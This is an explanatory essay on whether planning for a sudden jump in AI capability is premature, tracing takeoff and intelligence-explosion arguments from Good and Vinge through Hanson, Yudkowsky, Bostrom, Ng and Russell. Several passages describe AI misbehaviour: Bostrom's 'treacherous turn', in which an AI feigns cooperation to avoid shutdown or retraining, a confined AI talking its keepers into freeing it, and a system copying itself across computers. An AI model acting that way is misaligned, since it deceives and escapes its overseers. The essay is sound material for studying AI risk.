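# Sudden jumps in AI capability: the "cliff" metaphor and whether planning for one is premature

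## What the cliff stands for

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a "cliff" is a point at which the abilities of AI systems, or their effects on the world, change so abruptly that people have little time to react. The word is mostly used about superintelligence, AI that is better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Some researchers think governments and companies should prepare for such a point long before it arrives. Others reply that preparing is not yet useful, because the point is too distant or because people know too little about how AI would get there. The disagreement dates back to the 1960s and was still going on at the end of 2026.

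The cliff metaphor has no single author, and people use it in two ways. In the first, the cliff is the point on a graph of AI capability over time where the line turns almost straight up. *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, starts from two such graphs. One shows a step function, which jumps from one value to another with nothing in between, and the other shows a very steep slope that looks the same from a distance. In the second use, which appears in the work of the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, the cliff is a drop that people are travelling towards. Russell (2019) described a bus driver who speeds towards a cliff and trusts the fuel to run out first. Bengio, in *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development* (2025), described a car on a foggy mountain road with no guardrails.

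The cliff can stand for a sharp rise on a graph of AI capability or for the edge of a road, where going over means harm to people. Capability can rise sharply without harming anyone, and people can be badly hurt even when it rises slowly.

### Four claims in one word

People who warn of a cliff tend to claim at once that the change is steep, near, impossible to see in advance, and impossible to undo. People who tell others not to worry often accept that there is a cliff but say it is far away. Any of the four claims can be true while the rest are false, as a few invented cases show.

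A change can be sudden without being near, unpredictable or irreversible. Suppose a town passes a law today that hands all its trams over to software at midnight on 1 January 2070. The change takes a second, but it is decades away, everyone knows the date, and the town can put drivers back in the cabs the next morning. A change can also be near without having any of the other three properties. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software gets a little better every month and is on course to match the hospital's doctors by spring. The improvement is gradual, the staff can plot it, and they can switch the software off.

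A change can also surprise people without being sudden. Over the next sixty years, families might gradually come to let chatbots settle their quarrels, without any forecaster having thought of it. Any family could still stop. A gradual change that everyone expects can also be permanent. For example, furniture makers might replace their apprentices with machines over the same sixty years, knowing that the craft will be lost when the last people able to do the work by hand die around 2090.

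So evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. A forecast that puts superintelligence five years away does not, by itself, make a sudden jump more likely. Whether people could undo a change depends largely on what an AI system has already done by the time they notice. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), calls undoing such a change "correction". In his easy case, a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. In his hard case, a system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world, and getting rid of it may be very difficult.

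Kulveit, who leans towards gradual progress, thinks a gradual change could be irreversible even if it leaves time to reconsider. Developers might get nearly every individual human-level system to behave as intended, and humans might still end up powerless in a world they no longer understood.

### Takeoff, timelines and discontinuities

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People can combine any view on timelines with any view on how long takeoff will last. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the policy research organisation RAND, that even a forecast of human-level AI within a few years may be consistent with a gradual takeoff.

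Writers define "fast" and "slow" takeoffs differently, so two people could agree on every event in a takeoff and still disagree about whether it was slow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Sarma and colleagues report, classifies takeoffs by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, with decades or centuries being slow, months or years moderate, and minutes to days fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead, and calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one.

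Speed is also different from continuity. The chapter *Takeoff*, in an online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety, treats continuity as a question of how surprising progress is. Fast progress is continuous if it follows a predictable curve, and slow progress is discontinuous if it includes occasional unexpected jumps.

A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend, and there is a standard way to measure its size. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies by a group that researches the future of AI, counts how many years sooner the new result came than it would have at the earlier rate. Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and the trend had been two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.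 AI Impacts calls a jump of ten to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large.

When jumps are counted in years of progress at the previous rate, enormous changes can count as continuous in a field that is already moving quickly. If a quantity grows by 2% a year, a ten-year jump is an improvement of about 22%. If it doubles every year, a ten-year jump is about a thousandfold, and an eightfold gain over three years is not a jump because it matches the trend.

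Whether a change counts as a discontinuity also depends on which curve is fitted to the past data. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses world economic output over the last 10,000 years as its example. The industrial revolution looks sudden on that scale, but the whole series fits a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, with no break. The essay calls this "continuous, but fast".

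Kulveit thinks it matters a great deal whether capability truly jumps or only climbs very steeply, because a continuous rise has to pass through intermediate systems. Before there is an AI that deceives people expertly, there will be one that tries to and is bad at it. Developers who test for deception can catch that one, learn from it and pause. A commenter on the essay asked what good this does if training takes a system from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit answered that developers with sufficiently fast monitoring could still stop partway, and that they might well have such monitoring in place after some smaller accident. The disagreement is then about whether people can react in time, and a rise too fast for that is a cliff for practical purposes, even if it is continuous.

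Carlsmith takes the idea of a dramatic takeoff apart further. Besides plain speed, he separates the following:

- A discontinuous takeoff goes much faster than an extrapolation from history would have predicted.
- A concentrated takeoff leaves one actor or group with much more powerful AI than anyone else. The actor may be an AI system that has escaped control.
- In an intelligence explosion, AI helps to improve AI, and this feedback loop produces explosive growth for at least some period.
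- In recursive self-improvement, a particular AI system improves itself, then uses its improved abilities to do so again.

Sudden jumps, concentration, self-improvement and an intelligence explosion need not occur together. Suppose one company improves its systems by 30% a year and its rivals manage 20%. After twenty years it is about five times as far along as they are, so capability is concentrated without any sudden jump. Or suppose the world already has enough computers to run millions of copies of a human-level AI but lacks the program, a situation usually called a hardware overhang. Capability jumps the day someone writes the program, even though no AI has improved any other AI. Self-improvement need not lead to an explosion either, because each round may yield less than the one before until the process peters out. Carlsmith says that anyone who assumes otherwise needs to give an argument.

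Many writers use "recursive self-improvement" more loosely than Carlsmith does, to mean AI systems building better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. In this sense, the system doing the building can be different from the one it builds, and human engineers may still be involved.

### A smooth cause with an abrupt effect

Much of the worry about cliffs rests on threshold effects, in which a small, smooth change in a cause has a large effect once the cause passes a certain value. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of stopping the development of superintelligence, use nuclear fission to explain the idea in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

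When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Let *k* be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. After *n* generations, the number of neutrons is *k*ⁿ times what it was at the start. If a reaction starts with a million neutrons and *k* is 0.99, about 43 are left after 1,000 generations. If *k* is 1.01, there are about 21 billion. A little extra uranium moves *k* smoothly from one value to the other, and individual neutrons behave the same way in both cases.

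Past the threshold, the speed of growth depends on *k* and on how long each generation lasts. At a *k* of 1.01, the activity doubles about every 70 generations. If a generation lasted a day, doubling would take ten weeks, and an operator would have time to respond. It would take seven milliseconds if a generation lasted a ten-thousandth of a second.

A threshold also doesn't have to come as a surprise. Someone who measures *k* at 0.97, then 0.98, then 0.99 knows what is coming if they know from theory that the critical value is 1. Without the theory, they would see only three reactions that died out. Yudkowsky and Soares think we are in this second position with AI. They think AI that builds smarter AI could be such a feedback loop, and that the evolution of the human brain probably crossed a threshold of its own, but they say nobody knows where the thresholds for AI are or how close present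 systems are to them.

Chess offers a milder example from inside AI. The LessWrong post *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, which draws on the Anthropic researcher Andy Jones, reports that chess programs gained about 50 points a year for 40 years on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because by the usual Elo formula a swing that large takes about 760 points, or fifteen years at that rate. But the pattern is real, and the formula explains it. A program 1,600 points behind its opponent scores practically nothing, and one 600 points behind still scores only about 3%, so twenty years of steady improvement barely show in the results. Most of the change then comes quickly. Whether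 computer chess had a cliff therefore depends on whether one plots games won or ratings, and AI Impacts found no discontinuity in the ratings of the best programs from 1984 to 2018 equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

### Two arguments for waiting

People who call it premature to plan for a cliff rely on one of two arguments, and often on both without separating them. The argument from distance goes like this:

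1. AI that could bring about a cliff is decades away, if it is possible at all.
2. Preparing for it will take much less time than that.
3. The work will be no harder if it starts later, and until then money and attention do more good elsewhere.
4. So the work can wait.

Most statements of the argument stop at the first step and leave the step about preparation unstated. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared concern about superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, wrote that nobody has any idea how to build such machines and that many key innovations are still missing. Russell drew attention to the unstated step in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, pointing out that the right time to start preparing depends on how long the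 solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives.

The argument from ignorance is about the route:

1. Nobody knows what kind of system will reach the dangerous level, or by what steps.
2. A safeguard has to suit the system it restrains, so one that people design today will probably fit the wrong system.
3. The route will become clear before the danger arrives, and early enough for people to act.
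4. So planning should wait until people know more.

Sarma and colleagues describe a version of this view among researchers who expect deep learning, the method behind present AI, to run into fundamental limits. These researchers think that if AI needs a new foundation, the question of takeoff is premature until the gap in capability has closed, and that too much preparation has drawbacks of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares don't really dispute the opening premise. They also say that nobody knows the route, but they conclude that people must act soon. The two sides disagree about whether early safeguards would still work on later systems and how much warning there will be.

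Both arguments compare lengths of time. *T* is the time left before the dangerous point, *L* is the lead time a safeguard takes to prepare once work on it begins, and *W* is the warning time between the first clear signs of the dangerous point and the point itself. The argument from distance holds only if *L* is smaller than *T*. The argument from ignorance holds only if *L* is smaller than *W*, which is harder to satisfy because the signs are still to come, so *W* is shorter than *T*. If the danger is 30 years away and the safeguard takes ten years to build, there are 20 years to spare. But if everyone waits for the first clear signs, and they come only three years before the danger, the safeguard will be seven years late. A steep change, or a threshold that nobody can locate, shortens *W* without changing *T*.

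## 1965 to 2013: the idea that machine intelligence could suddenly accelerate itself

Much of the case for a steep change with little warning rests on the idea that machines could take over the work of improving machines. Its standard statement comes from the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, argued as follows:

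1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. People will have designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a machine that is better than people at design should be able to improve on it. But an explosion also requires that the later improvements don't shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and its successor scores 110. If each later gain is half the one before, the scores go 115, 117.5, 118.75 and never reach 120. If each machine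 is instead 10% better than the last, the 25th successor scores over 1,000. Good's argument also has no timescale for these steps. At five years per generation, those 25 successors would take 125 years.

Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good had given a reason to think the last stage of development would be short. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years went into the human form. Good inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine at the level of a baby to cost many times more, but one at the level of the baby Newton to cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then teach this machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

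Good guessed that this would happen in 1978, and in 1965 he still thought it more likely than not before the end of the century. Both forecasts were wrong about the timing, but that is only weak evidence about whether the feedback loop would run once it started. He also accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he would have bet against it.

### Vinge on what people could foresee

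In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) took up Good's argument and asked how much anyone could know about such an event beforehand. He called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity", a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reasoned that animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Machines that could do this much faster still would outpace humans roughly as humans outpace animals. The past pace of human invention would then be the wrong basis for forecasts.

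Vinge also doubted that people would see the moment itself coming. He thought the trigger might surprise even the researchers responsible, and imagined them protesting that all their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. He did expect symptoms beforehand, such as machines taking over higher and higher-level jobs. But people can tell from such symptoms only that the event is getting closer, not whether it is ten years away or one.

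He wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. If it was never going to happen, he wrote, people would see hardware progress level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware.

### The debate of 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts, mainly about "foom", their word for an intelligence explosion in one small project that soon outmatches the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought foom was likely and Hanson thought it was unlikely.

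Yudkowsky's first argument was that an AI could feed its gains back into its own intelligence. Humans have invented farming, science and computers, but they have never been able to use the results to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a technical report that grew out of the debate, illustrates this with Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power. If human researchers take 18 months to double the speed of computers and then run on those computers themselves, the next doubling takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and the speed becomes infinite after 36 months in total. Yudkowsky didn't believe the figure, and he expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. But he thought that faster engineers should make faster progress, and that anyone who extends the old curve unchanged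 is ignoring this.

He also argued that some insights unlock many others, the way learning to read lets a child learn from every book in the house. If AI research is missing an insight like that, the first project to find it could go from unimpressive to self-improving while its rivals are still stuck. His remaining argument compared humans with chimpanzees.

Hanson disagreed. He thought innovation consists mostly of many small contributions by different people, and that a team with a good idea of its own still gets nearly everything else it uses from outsiders. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Hanson's view with the path from mechanical gears to the steam engine to the railway, in which each invention gave people a starting point for the next.

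If a team with one ten-thousandth of the world's research capacity could double that capacity every month through its own discoveries, while the world's doubled every 15 years, it would overtake everyone else combined in a little over 13 months. If it instead got nearly all its improvements from outside, it would grow about as fast as everyone else and stay tiny by comparison.

In his report, Yudkowsky discusses when a leader can pull away like this. The most advanced country doesn't keep widening its lead, because knowledge crosses borders. At the time, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, since China could import knowledge that already existed. But improvements to the brains of early humans never spread to chimpanzees, who fell further and further behind. AI projects are more like countries if they publish their methods and can use each other's code,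 and more like species if they are secretive and their systems are incompatible. Yudkowsky leaned towards the species comparison, but he granted that open-source chess programs had sped up progress by sharing improvements, and this moved him some way towards Hanson's view.

They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson distrusted new concepts that nobody had tested on familiar cases, and preferred to extrapolate from history. He counted four earlier changes in the pace of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he estimated that another would probably come within a century and take a few years at most, after which the economy would double in "a week to a month". Yudkowsky replied that everyone who reasons this way picks a different set of precedents and gets a different answer. I think both complaints are fair. Four cases are far too few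 to support that doubling time, and nobody had measured the quantities in Yudkowsky's account either.

Hanson also forecast rapid growth. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. But he rejected the idea that one project would leave everyone else behind, so the dispute was more about concentration than speed.

### From returns to growth curves

In the 2013 report Yudkowsky argued that the central question is how large the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are. In other words, if an AI uses its ability to improve itself, how much more ability does it get? A common simplification, which is not Yudkowsky's own equation, is to let *A* stand for ability and assume that it grows at the rate

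d*A*/d*t* = *A*ʳ

where *r* measures how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. Dividing by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, *A*ʳ⁻¹. This falls as *A* rises if *r* is below 1, stays constant if *r* is exactly 1, and rises if *r* is above 1.

If *r* = 0.5 and *A* starts at 1, then *A* = (1 + *t*/2)². Ability keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. It reaches 4 at *t* = 2 and 100 at *t* = 18, by which time proportional growth has fallen from 100% per unit of time to 10%.

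With *r* = 2 the solution is *A* = 1/(1 − *t*). The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. Infinitely many doublings fit into one unit, so ability becomes infinite at *t* = 1.

| Time | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
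| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | – |

The Moore's Law example is a case of *r* = 2 because two effects multiply. Faster computers give the researchers more thinking time per month, and each hour of thinking adds more speed because the improvement is proportional to the computers' current speed. If the researchers benefit from every improvement immediately, instead of at the end of each doubling, the blow-up comes after about 26 months rather than 36.

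No real quantity becomes infinite, so some limit must slow the growth before then. The practical question is whether that happens below human level, a little above it or far above it.

The equation also shows why early measurements might give little warning. At *t* = 1, ability is 2.59 if *r* is 0.9, 2.72 if *r* is 1 and 2.87 if *r* is 1.1. Someone with slightly noisy data couldn't tell these apart. By *t* = 5 the figures are 58, 148 and 1,024, and if *r* is 1.1, ability goes to infinity at *t* = 10.

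Yudkowsky's own comparison was with the neutron multiplication factor *k* in a nuclear reactor, which doesn't map exactly onto *r* because a reaction with *k* below 1 dies out, while an AI with *r* below 1 keeps improving. For self-improvement to fizzle, returns have to fall off more sharply, as they do in Yudkowsky's example of logarithmic returns. If a million units of work yield 13.8 units of improvement, adding those 13.8 to the original million raises the yield by only about 0.00001.

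As in a chain reaction, the speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. An AI could reinvest quickly by rewriting its own code or renting more servers, but more slowly if it had to wait for someone to build a chip factory.

### Computing power and slow experiments

The equation has no term for computing power. If computing power is fixed, an AI can improve only its software, which will eventually be about as good as the hardware allows. Yudkowsky accepted that this ceiling exists but expected it to be high. His evidence included the chess program Deep Rybka 3, which was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, while running on about a fifth of the computing power. That is a large gain from software alone, but it was in a single game and took about a decade of human work.

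The equation also leaves out the time that experiments take. If a research project takes 90 days of thinking and ten days of waiting for results, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster finishes it in slightly more than ten days. That is an almost tenfold speed-up, and thinking even faster would barely increase it. The AI could still finish sooner by choosing better experiments or needing fewer of them, so the size of this bottleneck depends on the field. Yudkowsky conceded that technology for sensing and handling things tends to improve more slowly than computing.

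Finally, *r* need not stay constant, because the easy discoveries may run out. Yudkowsky's historical examples show different patterns. In chess, each equal gain in rating required multiplying the computing power. The chip maker Intel increased its research spending exponentially, and its chips improved exponentially at an even faster rate. Yudkowsky concluded that no single law covers all such cases, which means that nobody can simply look up the value of *r* for AI.

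### Chimpanzees and humans

A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's but the same main parts, and only a few hundred thousand generations of evolution separate the species. Yet humans have been to the Moon. Yudkowsky inferred that fairly modest changes to a brain can bring enormous gains in ability. Natural selection produced those changes without foresight, so engineers, or an AI redesigning itself, should be able to find similar ones much faster.

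He added that the fossil record shows no sign of improvements in intelligence getting harder. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million from there to *Homo sapiens*. This is rough evidence, since nobody knows how much intelligence improved in each interval. He had a better argument from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the human body's total. When the brain became more efficient, it could have shrunk and used less energy, but it grew instead, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy. That is decent evidence against sharply diminishing returns up to human level, but not much evidence about what happens above it.

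However, the Moon landings exaggerate the difference between individual human and chimpanzee brains, because no human could get there alone. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees, and speech and writing let each generation build on what earlier ones learned. If that explains most of the gap, it was a one-time gain, and an AI that learns from human writing starts with much of it. Yudkowsky answered that humans may have only just crossed the threshold of sharing knowledge, since software minds could copy themselves and pass on whole skills. He admitted that records of past growth could hardly settle the matter.

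The main reply to the chimpanzee argument is that evolution was not optimising for general intelligence. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and skill at science or engineering mostly did not do so among the ancestors of chimpanzees and humans. Once early humans began to compete through intelligence, selection began to favour it, so quick gains were to be expected. Paul Christiano later made this a central objection to the case for a fast takeoff. A bicycle maker that has cared only about comfort for fifty years may make its bicycles much faster in its first season of racing. A rival that has worked on speed all along will see no such jump, and AI developers are more like the rival because they already try to make their systems as capable as they can.

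In his report, Yudkowsky agreed that selection for intelligence had almost certainly intensified in human ancestors, but argued that this could not have offset strongly diminishing returns. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and takes about 875 generations to do so in a population of 500,000. If each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller advantage than the last, evolution would have more or less stalled.

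That is a good answer to someone who thinks intelligence gets steadily harder to improve. It doesn't answer Christiano's point, which is about whether the gains come as a surprise. So the comparison with chimpanzees is better evidence that modest changes can bring large gains than that AI developers will stumble on them suddenly. Still, developers can only optimise what they measure. If their tests are a poor guide to, say, the ability to do original research, they may be neglecting it much as evolution did. Yudkowsky was still using the comparison in 2025, when he and Nate Soares based an argument about thresholds on it in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*

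### What they concluded about preparing

Good wrote in 1965 that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and that it would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In 1962 he had wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

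Vinge thought neither confinement nor a ban would work. He argued that if a confined mind thought a million times faster than its keepers, it could give them "helpful advice" that would also set it free. A country that outlawed the technology would only ensure that someone else got it first. He believed people could still influence how the Singularity began, but he compared this to starting an avalanche and admitted that the right push might not be obvious.

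Yudkowsky drew the strongest conclusion in favour of early work. He argued that if an AI can go from unremarkable to superintelligent faster than people can respond, plans to restrain it after it shows signs of danger will probably fail. Researchers would have to work out beforehand how to give an AI goals that are good for people and that stay fixed as it changes itself. His argument didn't depend on the explosion being near. "I don't know which decade and you don't know either", he wrote, and his median forecast and that of the researcher Carl Shulman were 45 years apart. In terms of the earlier comparison, he thought *T* was unknown and *W* might be close to zero, so the work had to start now.

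He did not think a fast takeoff was bad in itself, since the result would depend on the AI's goals. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, went further, arguing that with well-designed systems a takeoff lasting hours or days would disrupt society less than one lasting years, because more intelligent systems would act with more insight. But a takeoff that fast would leave little chance to correct a bad design, which makes preparation more important.

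If Hanson is right, early work on a single runaway AI seems much less urgent. If many projects advance together, no single system determines the outcome, and people can learn from the problems of each generation before the next arrives. Hanson later made this an explicit argument for waiting, but it is in tension with his own growth forecast. If the economy doubled every month, a law that took two years to pass would take effect after 24 doublings, in an economy nearly 17 million times larger than the one it was written for.

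## 2014 to 2022: "too far away" and "wait until we know more"

In *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the debate to a wide readership, Nick Bostrom asked what people could still do once a takeoff had begun. If it lasted decades, governments could negotiate treaties, universities could train specialists, and engineers could try new safeguards when earlier ones failed. If it lasted months or a few years, people would have to rely on existing institutions and security systems because they would not have time to build new ones. If it lasted hours, it might be over before anyone noticed. At most, someone might take a simple, planned action, like a president opening the briefcase with the nuclear launch codes.

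Bostrom did not think early preparation was always useful. He expected a slow takeoff to make most of it obsolete, since people would see better solutions as they went along. The case for starting early therefore rested on faster takeoffs, which he thought more likely. His reasoning used a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for skill, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose engineers supply ten units of effort and the system supplies a number of units equal to its ability. The system does 9% of the work when its ability is 1 and 90% when its ability reaches 90. Each further gain then comes sooner than the last, unless recalcitrance rises about as fast as ability.

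Bostrom also thought the period before a takeoff could mislead people. An AI whose goals conflicted with its developers' might cooperate while it was weak, to avoid being shut down or retrained, and stop cooperating once it could resist them. He called this a "treacherous turn". Until then, the AI would appear safe in every test, so people waiting for a sign of danger would not see one.

### Mars, the asteroid and the bus

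Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, thought it was much too early for such worries. He explained his comparison with Mars in February 2015, in an interview that became Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Hundreds of years from now, he said, pollution might be killing people on an overcrowded Mars, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Stanford GSB (2017) reported a talk in which he used the comparison again and named job losses as the more serious problem.

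Ng's main reason was that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Translation programs had read far more text than any person could in a lifetime, but still translated worse than people who had read a tiny fraction of it. This shows that the programs of 2015 learned less from each sentence than humans do, but it doesn't show how long the missing ideas would take to find. Two years later, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. When the interviewer asked about the next 40 years, Ng described what was missing and gave no date. Later he said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and that he didn't know which. He couldn't see a route to the danger, so he inferred that it was far away.

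A panel of 17 researchers went further in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), the first report of AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI. They wrote in the overview that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell complained that they gave no argument for this. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

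Russell also thought Ng's comparison was false. Nobody was seriously trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments were already putting huge resources into more capable AI. A better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. To answer the argument that the risk was too far away, he imagined a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, then fifty years away. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could know beforehand how long stopping it would take.

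That is a good answer to anyone who thinks distance alone is enough reason to wait. It is a weaker answer to someone who thinks we know too little to plan, since astronomers can measure an asteroid and engineers can then design something to deflect it. Another of Russell's stories is closer to the situation with AI. In the version in TIME's *Stuart Russell*, an alien civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an out-of-office reply. Humanity knows almost nothing about the aliens, but few people would conclude that it should do nothing for 30 years.

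Russell compares researchers who work towards human-level AI while telling the public that it is too remote to worry about to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and trusts the fuel to run out first. Their reassurance amounts to predicting that their own field will fail. *AI Heading off Cliff* (2019) quotes him as saying, "I don't even believe that they believe it." This charge of dishonesty seems too strong, because a researcher can work on speech recognition and sincerely doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence. But with so many capable people trying to build human-level AI, it is risky for everyone else to assume that they will fail.

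### How much warning is enough

Unlike the asteroid's, AI's arrival date is unknown, so people who advise waiting need some sign of when to start preparing. Waiting is safe only if the warning time *W* is at least as long as the lead time *L* needed to prepare.

Suppose the first clear sign comes in 2040 and the dangerous point in 2048, so *W* is eight years. Researchers need six years to develop a safeguard, and companies and governments need three more to adopt it. The safeguard is in place in 2049, a year late. If people first spend two years arguing about whether the sign was real, it is in place in 2051. But if researchers did four of their six years of work before 2040, it is in place in 2047, even with the two-year delay.

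So people only need enough of a head start to cover the gap between lead time (*L*) and warning time (*W*). The average warning time is a poor guide to how big that head start should be. If *L* is eight years and *W* is equally likely to be two, six, ten or 14 years, the average warning is eight years, which is just long enough, but waiting still fails half the time. Doing two years of the work in advance would halve that risk, and doing six years of it would remove the risk.

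These calculations assume that a year of early work saves a year of work later. If the early researchers study the wrong kind of system, their year might save only a month, or nothing. Much of the disagreement between 2014 and 2022 was about how much early work would apply to later systems and how much warning there would be.

### Why people might not agree on a sign

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people would get no usable warning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work, because they would never agree that they had received one. His essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students on their own reported the smoke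 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing even when the smoke made them cough.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that each student looked to see how the others were reacting, while the others were also trying to look calm. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm rings, everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected AI to produce plenty of warning signs but no such shared signal.

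He also argued that experts often can't tell when a breakthrough is close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky chose these cases because the experts were wrong, and he granted that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right. But he thought that not seeing how to do something feels much the same whether the answer is fifty years away or two. If so, Ng's failure to see a route was weak evidence that a breakthrough was far away.

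At a conference where well-known AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking them, and the other a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The best programs then scored 50 to 60%. Within months, a program scored about 70%. The Winograd forecast seems to have held for its two years, but only just, since programs passed 80% in 2019.

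Surveys were no more reliable. Yudkowsky cites one in which 352 researchers estimated when there would be an even chance that machines could do all human work. Those asked about every "task" gave a date 44 years away, while those asked about every "occupation" gave one 121 years away. Yudkowsky concluded that the researchers had no real basis for either figure. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the second group had first given dates for several individual occupations, which may have pushed their final answer later. In 2019, Hanson took the same sort of inconsistency as a reason to distrust the shorter estimate.

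Yudkowsky's claim that there would never be an alarm was probably too strong. Another commenter noted that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, so governments or companies might agree on a sign beforehand and practise their response. Oren Etzioni, a member of the AI100 panel, later proposed a set of "canaries", achievements that would show human-level AI was getting close. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that AGI might follow these achievements too soon, in which case people should worry much earlier. In other words, *W* might still be shorter than *L*.

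The record of proposed signs supports Yudkowsky so far. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, people had suggested chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving cars as signs that AGI was imminent. AI systems have since done all of these without creating agreement that AGI is imminent.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Yudkowsky wrote that if people really meant to wait, they should be able to produce a schedule of what they would do and when. Robin Hanson came closer to this than most. He set out his reasons in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, and in a blog post, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Hanson, 2022). The argument runs roughly as follows:

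1. People learn to control a technology mainly by studying systems that exist and the ways they go wrong.
2. Money that people invest now will pay for more research later, when they will also know more.
3. So early work needs a special reason, such as a danger that would arrive too suddenly for anyone to deal with afterwards.
4. Foom would be such a reason, because people could influence it only before it started.
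5. Foom is unlikely, because innovation mostly consists of many small improvements.
6. Without foom, problems will appear first on a small scale, and competition, law and liability insurance will limit the damage.
7. So most of the work should wait.

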